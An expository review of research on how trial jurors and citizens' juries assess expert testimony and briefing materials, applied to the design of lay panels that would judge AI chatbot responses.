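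The failure is striking because the witness had told the jurors about the flaw. Chorn and Kovera acknowledged that a different cross-examination might have worked, though it is hard to see what else theirs could have included. In another experiment, cross-examination did help jurors recognise a missing control group. Perhaps most people already understand why a comparison matters and need only a reminder, but "the tester knew what to expect" does not sound like a serious problem to someone who has never seen expectations change a result.

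Legal training did not help much either. Chorn and Kovera gave 111 judges and 95 attorneys a summary of the same kind of evidence. The quality of the testing did not affect whether the judges would admit the evidence or how they rated its science. The attorneys' ratings depended on the test's reliability, but not on whether the tester knew what to expect.

An online study, *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, likewise found that the quality of a study's methods had no effect on judgments of guilt. The researchers warned against reading much into this, because participants saw short summaries in which the evidence always favoured innocence, with no discussion or opposing argument. This makes the study weak evidence about juries, but lay raters work under similar conditions.

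### The mitochondrial DNA trial

The fullest test of what jurors understand used 480 people who had come to a Delaware courthouse for jury duty. Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007), in *Science in the Jury Box*, showed them a filmed trial based on a real case and had them deliberate in 60 juries of eight. A masked man had robbed a bank, and police had found two hairs in the hood of a sweatshirt he threw away. The prosecution's expert said the mitochondrial DNA in the hairs matched the defendant's. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child, so relatives on the mother's side share it, and it identifies people much less precisely than the DNA in a cell's nucleus. The defence's expert disputed how much the match proved.

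Jurors learned the basic biology well. Before deliberating, 89% knew that nuclear DNA is better at proving identity. The researchers also planted a false lead, a half-brother who shared the defendant's father but not his mother. Neither the lawyers nor the experts explained that having a different mother ruled him out as a source of the hairs, but after deliberation 90% of jurors had worked it out.

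They had more trouble with a point on which the experts disagreed. A person's mitochondrial DNA can vary slightly from one part of the body to another (heteroplasmy), so the FBI did not rule people out over a single difference in the sequence. But its analyst testified that only one in 5,072 white men would match the hairs, a figure that counted only exact matches. The defence expert explained that near matches should count too. The prosecutor replied, wrongly, that this was irrelevant because the defendant himself showed no such variation.

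After deliberation, about two-thirds of jurors answered correctly when asked about the prosecutor's claim, but in the recordings several juries discussed the claim and accepted it. One juror reasoned that the defendant's lack of heteroplasmy let her exclude the near matches, which brought her back to "the 99.98% that it was from him". Treating that figure, which is 100% minus one in 5,072, as the probability that the hairs were his was a second mistake. In a region with 50,000 white men, about ten would match by chance, so the match alone could not make it 99.98% likely that the hairs came from the defendant. Lawyers call a similar mistake about guilt the prosecutor's fallacy.

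Neither expert claimed that the samples were contaminated, but 24% of jurors thought contamination was at least somewhat likely. Jurors with more reservations about science in general were more likely to suspect contamination and understood less of the DNA evidence. Hans and colleagues could not tell whether distrust had kept these jurors from paying attention or whether failing to follow the evidence had made them trust it less.

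The trial also tested four aids, each given to some of the jurors: taking notes, putting questions to the experts, a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, and a checklist to guide their decision. Hans reports that the notebooks and checklists improved performance most. Notes and questions made no difference, although they often help in other studies. The filmed trial lasted only an hour and had two experts, so jurors may not have had much to forget. The notebooks and checklists may also have helped because they gave jurors information about what mattered, whereas notes preserve only what a juror has already noticed.

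### The case in the jurors' favour

Hans is more optimistic about juries than the experiments on flawed research would suggest, largely because juries appear to do better in real trials than in laboratory ones. In a classic American study, judges recorded the verdict they would have given in jury trials, and they agreed with the jury 78% of the time in both criminal and civil cases. They disagreed about as often in simple cases as in complex ones. If juries often went wrong because they misunderstood the science, judges should have disagreed with them more in the complex cases.

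This argument assumes that judges understand the science better than jurors do, and the experiment with the 111 judges gives some reason to doubt that. If judges and jurors misread the evidence in the same way, they would agree and both be wrong. Hans accepts that judges can make mistakes, but answers that a judge is the right comparison because the alternative to a jury trial is a trial by a judge. That is a good reason for a court to keep its juries, but a developer who wants to know whether an AI's medical answer is true can ask a physician.

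Richard Lempert reviewed 13 long or technical trials that scholars or journalists had examined closely, and assessed the verdicts without relying on what a judge would have decided. He rated 11 of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible, and blamed the poorer ones largely on lawyers and judges. In one asbestos trial, the plaintiffs' expert said that the lung disease asbestosis gets progressively worse, and the defence called nobody to explain that its course varies. The jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst-affected one. The jurors had reasoned sensibly from one-sided evidence, and a rater who reads a single chatbot answer also sees only one side.

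Real jurors also pay attention to the substance of expert testimony. Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues studied 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. Jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% concerned credentials or experience, while a third concerned what had caused the harm in dispute. In the recorded deliberations, the jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

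In the DNA trial, too, scores rose slightly after deliberation, from an average of 5.6 to 5.8 on eight factual questions. Jurors with less formal education gained the most, but a juror's level of education made more difference to the score than deliberation did. Every jury deliberated, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the gain came from answering the questions a second time.

### When jurors fall back on credentials and manner

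Jurors rely more on an expert's credentials, pay and manner when they cannot follow the testimony or have little interest in trying. In earlier research, mock jurors who heard testimony in complex language were less likely to recognise flaws in the science and more likely to go by the expert's pay and how often he had testified. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) tested what happens when such jurors deliberate, using 32 juries of six students. Half of the students enjoyed effortful thinking and half did not.

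The students heard two experts disagree about whether an industrial chemical had caused a worker's cancer. One relied on a sound study of rats, and the other on a study with no control group, unrealistic doses and no peer review. The experts had similar credentials and fees, so the students couldn't use either to tell who was right. Lawyers attacked both experts over their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. For half of the juries, the lawyer also exposed the flaws in the weaker study. The students rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6.

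| What the lawyer attacked in the weaker expert | Stronger expert's lead before discussion | Lead after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials, pay and the flaws in the study | 0.07 | 1.55 |
| Credentials and pay only | −0.24 | 0.40 |

Students in both conditions first gave the two experts nearly equal ratings. When the lawyer had pointed out the flaws, discussion led students to rate the stronger expert much higher than the other. This was a better result than Levett and Kovera's, because students came to trust one expert more and the other less. Without the lawyer's help, students who disliked effortful thinking tended to become less accurate as they talked, although this result fell just short of statistical significance. A group seems to need some good criticism before discussion helps it much.

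About 80% of the juries' comments on the experts concerned the content of the testimony, and 14% concerned matters such as credentials, pay or manner of speaking. Yet only 13 of the 32 juries reached a unanimous verdict for the side with the better science. The other 19 either chose the wrong side or could not agree in half an hour. Discussing the evidence therefore does not guarantee that jurors will judge it correctly, and Diamond's finding that real jurors ask substantive questions does not show that they understood the answers.

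### What carries over to judging AI responses

A lay rater who scores chatbot answers online has less of Goldman's five kinds of evidence to go on than a juror does.

| Evidence | A juror in a trial | A lay rater with a chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Each side attacks the other's case | One argument, or two answers that do not address each other |
| Agreement | Other experts may testify | Further answers, often from the same model |
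| Credentials | Lawyers can question them | The answer usually has no named author |
| Interests | Fees and past clients may come out | The company's interests apply to every answer alike |
| Track record | Sometimes known | At best, the model's average score on other questions |

Developers often show raters two answers side by side. The answers don't respond to each other as experts in a debate would, so the rater cannot see which one survives criticism. If one model wrote both, their agreement on a point adds little evidence, much as a follower's agreement adds little to a leader's opinion. When Chandak and colleagues tested models on psychiatric and other dilemmas, most gave the same recommendation nearly every time. A rater who took ten identical replies for ten independent opinions would be far too confident.

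The rater is left to judge by manner. Brewer's warning about manner applies especially strongly to chatbots, because training on ratings can make a confident tone more common whether or not the content is right. An opposing lawyer questions a coached witness, but a chatbot's answer goes unchallenged unless the rater questions it herself. People in the British medical trial could ask follow-up questions, and they were still not good at picking out the right suggestions.

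A rater could know a model's track record, since developers can publish how often it has been right about similar questions. This would be more useful to her than the tone of the answer. But she still couldn't use it to decide which of two answers from the same model is wrong, which is what developers usually pay her to do.

A lay panel can make up for some of what a lone rater lacks. The jury research supports giving panel members a glossary and a checklist, letting them discuss the case, and having someone explain the particular flaws in an answer in terms they can follow. The explanation matters most when untrained people don't know why a flaw is serious. It could come from a specialist, as when citizens' juries hear witnesses on policy, or from a second AI system that argues against the first.

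The critic may also make panel members distrust everything, as the opposing expert did in Levett and Kovera's study. Before relying on a critic, a developer should test it on a mix of sound and flawed answers and count how many sound ones the panel begins to reject.

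## Do expert witnesses inform a citizens' jury or steer it?

Citizens' juries are a type of mini-public, a body of citizens, usually chosen by lot, that learns about an issue, discusses it and gives a judgment. They are the closest existing model for a lay panel that judges technically complex AI cases. In a court case, opposing lawyers choose the experts, but in a citizens' jury the organisers do, and they may want a particular answer or know only one kind of expert. If an AI developer set up such a panel, the developer would choose the experts.

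Jurors who change their minds after hearing experts may simply have learned a relevant fact, so the change alone doesn't show that the witnesses steered them. A better test is whether a different set of equally competent witnesses would have moved the jury in the same direction. If so, the witnesses informed the jury, but if the verdict depends on which competent experts the organisers invited, the witnesses steered it, even if nobody meant to. Researchers have rarely run this test, so most of the evidence is indirect.

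### From the question to the verdict

In the winter of 2013–14, researchers ran three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland, with 47 members in total. Each jury met on two Saturdays a few weeks apart. The researchers later interviewed the witnesses and studied the transcripts, so these juries give an unusually full picture of the process.

Organisers who offer a jury a few fixed options decide beforehand what it can recommend. In Scotland, a supervisory board instead wrote a question asking what principles should guide decisions about wind farms, and why, which left jurors free to propose their own. A polling company then recruited the jurors in the street and at home without telling them the topic, so that people with strong feelings about wind farms could not volunteer for that reason.

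The organisers had the most trouble with choosing the witnesses. They approached 25 people to get seven, and two-thirds of the candidates declined for lack of time. One of the seven was a member of the supervisory board, who stepped in because the organisers could find nobody else. All seven were men, and the three who spoke for wind power worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body. Nobody planned this line-up, but a jury that meets on Saturdays and pays its witnesses only their expenses will mostly hear from people who already care strongly about the subject.

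In most other cases outsiders cannot tell how organisers chose the witnesses. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts, Salamon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the public reports of 23 British mini-publics on climate change, which heard 476 witnesses. Every report described the citizens who took part, but none gave the same information about the witnesses or explained in detail how organisers picked them. Only 45 of the witnesses appeared at more than one event, so organisers were not simply inviting the same few experts. But the reports do not contain enough information to show whether any line-up was balanced.

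On the first Saturday, each Scottish jury heard one witness who introduced the subject, two who favoured wind farms and two who opposed them. The witnesses spoke for 10 to 15 minutes and then took questions for about 20. A coin toss decided which side went first. The introductory witness was meant to be neutral, but jurors and other witnesses doubted that he was. Unlike the advocates, he had no opponent, and one witness complained that "there's nobody to cross-examine him". The organisers had asked all the witnesses to send their slides in advance, but none did, so nobody checked the evidence before the jurors saw it.

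The organisers wanted the witnesses to help jurors make sense of the topic, but at least three of the seven thought their job was to educate, and four doubted that jurors could learn much in the time. An expert with such doubts may be tempted to give jurors conclusions without the reasoning.

The witnesses did not attend on the second Saturday, when the jurors drafted their principles in small groups, merged them and voted. But two of the organisers sat in as "information officers". They looked up points from the testimony and a handbook, and sometimes challenged a consensus that they thought uncritical. This probably improved the discussion, but it also meant that two organisers took part in the deliberations that produced the jury's principles.

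Experts sometimes help shape the verdict too. In Scotland's Climate Assembly, which Roberts and colleagues examined most closely, members of the expert group that identified the witnesses also helped design the event, gave evidence and commented on the draft recommendations. An expert with all these roles could influence what the assembly discussed, what it heard and how it worded its conclusions.

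### When jurors take experts on trust

The Scottish jurors treated expert evidence in different ways. On health and the environment, they tended to look for an authority that would settle the matter. They kept asking for clear and unbiased facts but did not discuss what would make a fact unbiased. In Aberfeldy, jurors who could not decide whether wind farms harm the neighbours' health fell back on "not proven", a verdict in Scottish criminal courts. A few jurors dismissed the science because they had always opposed wind farms.

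The jurors were much more active on economics. In Helensburgh, one juror wanted to know what a wind farm costs to build, how much the developer pays for the land and where the money comes from. The group then proposed an itemised bill that a community could compare with its savings on electricity. These jurors used the experts' figures to reason for themselves.

The likely reason is that everyone pays bills and knows what to ask about them, whereas few people have experience assessing health risks. The researchers did not vary the topic experimentally, so the contrast is suggestive at best. If it holds, jurors will defer most on the cases where a developer most needs them to think for themselves, such as those involving protein design, which hardly anyone on a lay panel would have experience with.

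### The Finnish experiment

In March 2021, researchers in Finland tested whether the choice and order of experts affect what citizens conclude. They wrote to 6,000 randomly selected residents. Of these, 163 volunteered and 70 took part in a weekend of online discussion about COVID-19 restrictions. The researchers split the 70 into two groups of 35 that had no contact with each other. Both groups questioned the same four experts, but in opposite orders.

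| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | A professor of public law and a sociologist | A city's medical superintendent and an epidemiologist |
| Sunday | The medical superintendent and the epidemiologist | The law professor and the sociologist |

The researchers expected the health experts to make people more supportive of restrictions, and the legal and social experts to make them more critical. They also expected whichever pair came first to have more influence, because early speakers can set the terms of a discussion.

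Participants watched a short video about each expert's background, then met in groups of six to eight to write their own questions. The experts gave no lectures and had not seen the questions in advance. They had about two minutes for each answer, and the small groups then discussed what they had heard. Participants filled in a survey when they signed up, on Saturday after the discussions, and at the end of Sunday.

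The experts' fields shaped the conversation. Participants asked the lawyer and the sociologist about emergency powers and the side effects of restrictions, and asked the health experts about vaccines and new variants. In their answers, the lawyer and the sociologist stressed basic rights and inequality, while the health experts worried more about people who ignored the rules.

Opinions changed much less. After hearing the health experts on Saturday, group B agreed more strongly that the government should rely on clear restrictions and orders instead of recommendations. The group moved back on Sunday after hearing the legal and social experts. Any changes on two other statements, about basic rights and about protecting hospitals at great cost, were too small to distinguish from chance.

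The researchers also combined participants' support for five specific restrictions, such as closing schools, into an index from 0 to 50. The average started at 36.24 and rose slightly in both groups. On Saturday, group B heard the health experts, but group A's support rose 0.66 points more. On Sunday, group A heard them, but group B's support rose 0.31 points more. Both differences run against the researchers' prediction and are small enough to be chance. Some of the general rise probably came from news that infections were increasing. In a separate survey of 131 people that month, the average was 38.91.

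The researchers concluded that neither the experts' field nor the order of the hearings systematically affected opinions. They suggested that participants may have resisted domination because they wrote the questions themselves.

### What the Finnish result leaves open

With 35 people in each group, the experiment could detect only a fairly large effect. The smallest effect on the index that it had a good chance (80%) of detecting is roughly

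$$2.8\,\sigma\,\sqrt{2(1-r)}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of people's scores (11.46 at sign-up), $r$ is the correlation between a person's scores on two occasions, and $n$ is the number of people in each group. If $r$ was 0.8, the smallest detectable effect was about 4.9 points. Hearing the health experts first could have raised support by three points and the researchers would probably have missed it.

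The true threshold was probably higher, because people who talk together grow more alike. If $m$ people discuss an issue in a group and their opinions correlate at $\rho$, each person supplies less new information, and the effective sample shrinks by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

For discussion groups of seven and a modest correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.6. Each group of 35 would then count as about 22 independent people, and the smallest detectable effect would rise to about six points.

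The participants were also probably harder to sway than most people. They had volunteered to spend a weekend questioning experts, and 64% of the 70 had a high level of education, compared with 23% of Finns. They had also lived under the restrictions for a year, so unlike a panel on an unfamiliar technical question, they could test what the experts told them against their own experience.

The experts were moderate and agreed on a good deal. The law professor had advised on the pandemic legislation and the medical superintendent was helping to carry it out. Both pairs told participants that Finland had done relatively well. By Sunday evening everyone had heard the same four experts, so the experiment could not detect any influence that all four shared. Detecting it would require another group that heard different experts or none. The control survey partly makes up for this, but it was small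 and did not follow the same people over time.

Group B's temporary shift may be the most useful finding for a developer. It disappeared because the organisers brought in two more experts with a different emphasis. If the weekend had ended on Saturday, the group would have reported stronger support for mandatory rules, and nobody would have known that the shift was temporary. A panel that hears only biosecurity specialists, or only biologists frustrated by refusals, also gives its verdict before hearing experts with a different emphasis.

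### What 92 studies suggest

The conference paper *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* (Newig) reviews 92 empirical studies of citizens' assemblies and other mini-publics. It finds substantial evidence that experts influence both the discussion and the recommendations by framing the issue, setting the agenda, and knowing things that citizens cannot check. Citizens also defer to experts' authority, and facilitators affect how expert evidence enters the discussion. These effects are strongest when time is short, when the subject is highly technical, and when the organisers choose experts from a narrow range or do not explain their choice.

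Newig does not see influence as a problem in itself. Where assemblies had plenty of time, competing experts, neutral facilitators and protection for citizens' independence, participants reinterpreted what the experts told them and reached their own judgments. Such conditions could explain why the Finnish researchers found so little influence. Their participants set the questions and heard two contrasting pairs of experts, though they had only about eight hours.

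The European Consortium for Political Research publishes the paper's abstract openly but directs conference participants to an app for the full text. The abstract omits how many of the 92 studies found each effect and how large the effects were. Its claim that influence becomes undue only under certain conditions also depends on how each study defined "undue". On a factual question, a citizen who asserts her independence from experts may judge worse than if she had relied on them.

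Even so, a developer's panel on technically complex cases might well meet the conditions under which experts dominate. The subject would be difficult, the sessions would probably be short because they are expensive, and the developer would choose the experts from the people it already works with.

### How citizens in Oregon judged technical claims

Jurors also need a way to decide which expert claims to accept. Rountree (2021), in *Judging Technical Claims in Democratic Deliberation*, studied recordings of two 2012 panels of Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a mini-public that examines proposals before a statewide vote. Each panel has 24 citizens, chosen at random to reflect the state's population. They spend five days hearing advocates and experts, then write a one-page statement that the state sends to every registered voter's household. One panel considered whether to allow private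 casinos, and the other whether to give schools the tax money that Oregon returns to companies when revenue exceeds forecasts.

On their first day, both panels drew up long lists of what makes information reliable, including neutrality, relevance and clarity. By the end of the week, verifiability had replaced most of the other standards. A claim met this standard if it pointed to a document or number that somebody could check, even if panelists did not check it themselves.

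This standard worked well for documents. Opponents of private casinos told the panel that the state had agreements with Native American tribes that ruled such casinos out. One panelist insisted on "a hard copy". When the text arrived, the panel saw that this claim was misleading, because the agreement only set out what would happen if Oregon allowed private casinos and did not promise to keep them out. The panel kept to this reading although advocates for the tribes objected.

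It worked less well on forecasts. Both sides brought economists, who gave different figures for the effect of private casinos, and one panelist called such estimates "a scientific wild-assed guess". The panel told voters that economists disagreed. It also changed a statement that private casinos "would" hurt the tribes' casinos to "could", because panelists felt they had no evidence for "would". These statements were honest but gave voters little help with a question that mattered a great deal to the decision.

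The standard can also exclude calculations that would help voters interpret the facts. The panel reported that the state lottery received about 65 cents of every dollar of revenue from its video terminals and would receive 25 cents of every dollar from a private casino. On those figures, a casino would have to take in $2.60 to replace the lottery's share of each dollar lost at the terminals. Some panelists wanted to include a similar calculation, but the group left it out because it relied on the assumption that gamblers would simply switch from the terminals to the casino. Voters received two correct figures without an explanation of why they mattered.

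Panelists could still accept a forecast because it had a respectable source. On the tax measure, one panelist defended the claim that businesses would not suffer by pointing out that it came from an institute of applied economics, and another said that the source made it "factual". The panelists also cared less about bias than their first-day list suggested. They were suspicious of witnesses with an interest in the outcome but still called those who seemed best able to answer a question. This was sensible, since almost everyone who knows a local issue well has a stake in it.

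One panelist suggested another way to deal with uncertainty. He had asked a doctor whether casinos cause more problem gambling, and because the doctor could not cite any research, the panelist argued that the claim should not appear among the key findings. The other panelists were not persuaded. His rule would have produced firmer statements, but it favours whichever side does not have to prove anything.

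Rountree examined only two panels, both on economic questions that had been little researched, and citizens might settle more disputes where there is plenty of evidence. But the same habits would cause trouble in judging AI responses. An invented citation would look verifiable. Whether an AI should refuse to help with a grant proposal for virus research depends partly on how likely misuse is, which nobody can look up. A panel that accepted only verifiable claims would tend to conclude that the request "could" be dangerous, which is true of nearly every dual-use request.

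### The UK juries on accuracy and explanation

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions when doing so makes the systems less accurate. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and a research centre at the University of Manchester commissioned the juries. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. Most jurors had answered an advertisement on a job website, and the organisers selected the jurors to match the population of England.

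According to the ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), Sonia Olhede told the jurors about the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and Rhiannon Webster explained the law. Andre Freitas then argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield argued for putting explanations first. A fifth expert described what kind of explanation each system could give. Jurors also watched interviews with people connected to each of the four scenarios, two of which were medical.

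In each scenario jurors chose among three imaginary systems. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report the votes of all 36 jurors:

| System | Diagnosing a stroke | Matching a kidney to a patient | Shortlisting job applicants | Choosing offenders for rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
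| 85% accurate, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| 95% accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

Jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy in medicine, where they thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One group compared a transplant match to a lottery win, where you only need to know that you have won. More jurors wanted reasons for decisions about job applicants and offenders, so that people could improve, challenge a decision or expose bias.

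Nobody can tell how much the witnesses influenced these votes, because the jurors did not vote on the same question before and after the hearings. The closest earlier measurement is a question that applicants answered during recruitment. Of the 36 people who became jurors, 23 were uncomfortable with fully automated decisions, even as the systems grew more accurate. By the end, at least 31 preferred the unexplained system in each medical scenario. The evidence may have reassured them, but the recruitment question did not mention medicine or offer a choice between systems, so they could have given both answers without changing their minds.

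Some of the jurors' reasons drew on what the witnesses said. One Coventry juror wrote that, according to the evidence, most stroke patients do not ask how the diagnosis was made. The choice of witnesses also varied with the topic. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, who could speak for the people the decision affects. In the others, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice specialists, who would use the system. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the comparison. Hearing from a rejected job applicant might well have changed the votes on recruitment, though the direction is not obvious.

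The witnesses did not fully determine the juries' views, because both juries heard the same presentations and still disagreed on recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose the middle system, while Manchester's votes split equally among the three. If the juries had the same underlying preferences and jurors voted independently, a gap that wide would occur only about 2% of the time. It is less surprising as the widest gap in four scenarios. Jurors also talk before they vote, so their votes may not be independent, and an argument that catches on early may persuade much of the jury.

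The numbers in the question probably swayed the medical votes more than any witness did. Of every 1,000 patients, the most accurate system would misjudge 50 and the fully explained system 250, so choosing an explanation meant accepting 200 more wrong decisions. The organisers chose these figures to give jurors a clear choice and did not take them from real systems. In practice the gap may be much smaller or absent. An explanation could also help a doctor catch some of the errors, which fixed accuracy figures don't account for.

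The ICO acknowledged that the accuracy of some AI systems had arguably been overstated and information about their robustness left out, and that these choices may have led jurors to favour accuracy. The questions also invited jurors to think about the majority who get a correct decision. When the ICO showed the results to people from industry, some wondered whether jurors would have voted the same way if asked to imagine being a patient who was misdiagnosed. An independent three-person panel had already checked every presentation and questionnaire for bias. Such a panel can tell whether each witness is fair, but it is less likely to object to a choice that shapes the whole event.

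People who heard no witnesses also put accuracy first. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, participants read short definitions of accuracy and explainability, then weighed one against the other for five uses of AI. Their answers are some evidence that the witnesses did not create the jurors' preference. But the participants had also read that more accurate systems are often harder to explain, so the survey cannot show what people would think if they doubted that premise.

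### Reducing the organisers' influence

One remedy is to let jurors choose some of the witnesses, and one British climate assembly let its members ask for extra speakers. This works poorly at the start, when jurors don't yet know what they need to find out and may prefer people who agree with them. A jury on nuclear power in Australia dealt with this by first hearing experts the organisers had chosen, then picking others from a list. Letting jurors write the questions, as in Finland, is easier to arrange and gives them some control over the agenda even when they have no say in who the witnesses are.

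Organisers can also change the experts' role. An independent evaluation of Wellcome Connecting Science's *UK Citizens’ Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) praised the organisers for presenting experts as "conversation partners" who did not impose their views. Several of the Scottish witnesses would have liked something similar, and found speeches for and against too crude for a subject with more than two sides. The evaluation did not test whether friendlier experts have less influence, and people may be more likely to believe someone they have enjoyed talking to.

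It also helps if different people organise the jury, give evidence and analyse the results. In *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022) describe a one-day jury of 12 people on data-driven systems, in which two of the researchers were the only expert witnesses and the third facilitated. They argue that any expert would have shaped the discussion, and they explain how their own backgrounds may have done so. No expert is neutral, but outside witnesses would at least have had different biases from the people who wrote the question. In the UK juries on AI, by contrast, the researchers who designed the events took no part in interpreting what the jurors said.

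The other common recommendations are more time and publicity. More time lets jurors hear from competing experts and question them again, though five days did not correct the framing of the UK juries. Some organisers stream the hearings online so that outside specialists can catch false claims. A developer may not be able to stream hearings on dual-use requests, because the evidence could be dangerous. It could still publish why it chose each witness and what kinds of experts declined.

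None of these remedies shows whether the witnesses steered a particular panel. To find that out, a developer could give the same cases to several panels, each with different but equally qualified witnesses, and have every member judge the cases before and after the hearings. A panel with no witnesses would show how much people change their minds just by talking to each other. If the panels reach roughly the same judgments whichever witnesses they hear, their labels reflect more than the developer's choice of experts.

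Several small panels would be better for this than a few large ones. Suppose the developer can afford 72 people, and opinions within a panel correlate at 0.1 after discussion. By the formula for the Finnish groups, two panels of 36 provide about as much information as 16 people judging independently, while six panels of 12 provide as much as 34. With six panels, the developer can also try each set of witnesses more than once, so that it doesn't mistake one unusually persuasive juror's influence for an expert's.

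## What do briefing materials change, and can an AI system act as the adviser?

Organisers of mini-publics usually give participants written briefing materials and witnesses to question. In *Evidence in Deliberative Mini-Publics*, Curato, Farrell and colleagues (2023) attribute much of what participants learn to the combination. A panel that labels AI responses would have to rely mostly on the written materials, because few specialists could appear in person for hundreds of cases. Whether that would be enough depends partly on whether people change their minds when they receive information or when they discuss it.

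### When jurors change their minds

An Australian citizens' jury gave researchers an early chance to measure the two separately. Twelve people from Far North Queensland spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through protected rainforest. Two isolated communities used the road, and environmental groups wanted it closed. *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) reports that the jurors visited the road on the first day, questioned witnesses on the next two, and spent the last day discussing the evidence and writing a report. At the start and the end, each juror privately ranked five options, from surfacing the road with bitumen to closing it.

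At first, seven of the 12 jurors ranked closing the road last and two ranked it first. By the end, seven ranked it first and nobody ranked it last. The witnesses had weakened popular claims on both sides. Campaigners had long warned that mud from the road was damaging the coral reef, but research had found no such damage. Supporters of the road said that residents depended on it, but jurors learned that the government was already upgrading an inland route.

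Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, used another survey, taken after the last witness, to find out when the jurors' attitudes changed. Attitudes changed more while jurors were gathering information than during the formal discussion on the last day. This may be because the information phase came first and lasted three times as long. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, report that Goodin and Niemeyer replied that attitudes had not changed steadily or in proportion to the time spent.

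Jurors also did much more than read during the information phase. They met on their own several times and worked out together what to ask each witness. They knew they would soon have to defend a position in front of the others, and Goodin and Niemeyer think this made them weigh the evidence more carefully in private.

Thompson and colleagues ran a similar test on the three Scottish wind-farm juries, where the hearings and the discussion each took one day. The 47 jurors filled in four questionnaires, and the researchers combined the answers into three scales, on which a positive score means a favourable view of wind power.

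| Average score | Before the hearings | After the hearings | Two or three weeks later | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power and energy policy (−12 to 12) | 2.64 | −0.47 | −0.49 | −1.30 |
| Wind farms in the local area (−14 to 14) | 0.17 | −2.19 | −2.00 | −2.53 |
| Planning of wind farms (−14 to 14) | 3.85 | 1.62 | 1.40 | 0.91 |

On each scale, more than three-quarters of the total change came during the day of hearings. The averages barely changed in the weeks between the two meetings, although 88% of jurors looked for more information then, whether in the handbook, in the witnesses' written answers, online or from family and friends. Reading at home may do little for people who have just spent a day questioning experts, though it might do more for people who start with no information.

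The same programme also affected juries differently. The average score on the energy policy scale fell by 7.00 points during the hearings in Helensburgh, 1.93 in Coldstream and 1.06 in Aberfeldy. Helensburgh and Aberfeldy heard the same five witnesses, but two of the five were different in Coldstream. Helensburgh's jury had started out less favourable, and its one consistent supporter of wind farms reported feeling like "the only one". A developer who gave two panels the same briefing could therefore get different labels because of who was on them.

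Other evidence suggests that discussion plays a larger part. Thompson and colleagues describe a 2011 Irish mini-public in which a control group received the same information packs as the participants but never met to deliberate, and its opinions changed less. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* notes that researchers still disagree about whether information or discussion causes more of the change. The Australian and Scottish results show that people's opinions can change a lot before they formally debate an issue, but those people, unlike a lone rater with a page of facts, had questioned witnesses and expected to justify themselves to a group.

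### What people learned in Finland

People can change their minds without learning anything, so it helps to test their knowledge directly. In November 2006, 135 people in Finland spent a day considering whether the country should build a sixth nuclear power plant (Grönlund, Setälä and Herne, 2008, *Deliberation and Civic Virtue*). They took a quiz, read briefing materials, and spent two hours hearing and questioning two supporters and two opponents of nuclear power. They then talked for three hours in 12 small groups, six of which decided by secret ballot and six of which had to write a joint statement. At the end, they handed back the briefing and took the quiz again.

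| Average number of correct answers | Before | After | Gain in ballot groups | Gain in joint-statement groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six energy questions that the briefing answered | 2.86 | 4.10 | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| Four other energy questions | 2.06 | 2.45 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Five questions on general politics | 2.84 | 2.84 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

Scores on the questions the briefing answered rose from 48% to 68%. Scores on the politics questions stayed level, so participants had not simply become better at taking the quiz. They also learned a little that was not in the briefing, possibly from the experts or from one another.

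Grönlund and colleagues tested knowledge only at the beginning and end of the day, so they could not separate the effect of the information from that of the discussion. But every group had the same briefing and the same experts, so the larger gains in the groups that wrote a statement suggest that people learned more when they had to agree on a text. The difference was small, less than a third of a question on each set of energy questions. *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power* (Setälä, Grönlund and Herne, 2010) found that the decision method made no systematic difference to how opinions changed or to signs of social pressure.

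Developers running a labelling project cannot assume that people know the facts they have been given. After a day of reading, hearings and discussion, participants still got almost a third of the questions on the briefing wrong, even though 17% of them held at least a master's degree, compared with 7% nationally in Finland.

### How organisers try to keep a briefing balanced

One common safeguard is to give rival sides joint control of the information. The board that oversaw the Scottish juries included both advocates and opponents of wind farms, and it supervised the independent group that wrote the jurors' handbook. Each side can then object to claims that the other would let through. This is better at catching errors and loaded language than at bringing in facts that neither side cares about, since nobody on the board has a reason to ask for them.

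Another safeguard is to let participants choose some of the experts, as the Australian jury on nuclear power did. *Hearing from Experts* (Carson, 2017) describes how the newDemocracy Foundation, which runs citizens' juries in Australia, then has each expert move between small groups, answering questions for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, with no long speeches. Carson worries that a charismatic speaker with little to say can be very convincing, while one with solid evidence may not be. A written sheet would remove the influence of charisma, but readers could not ask about whatever puzzles them.

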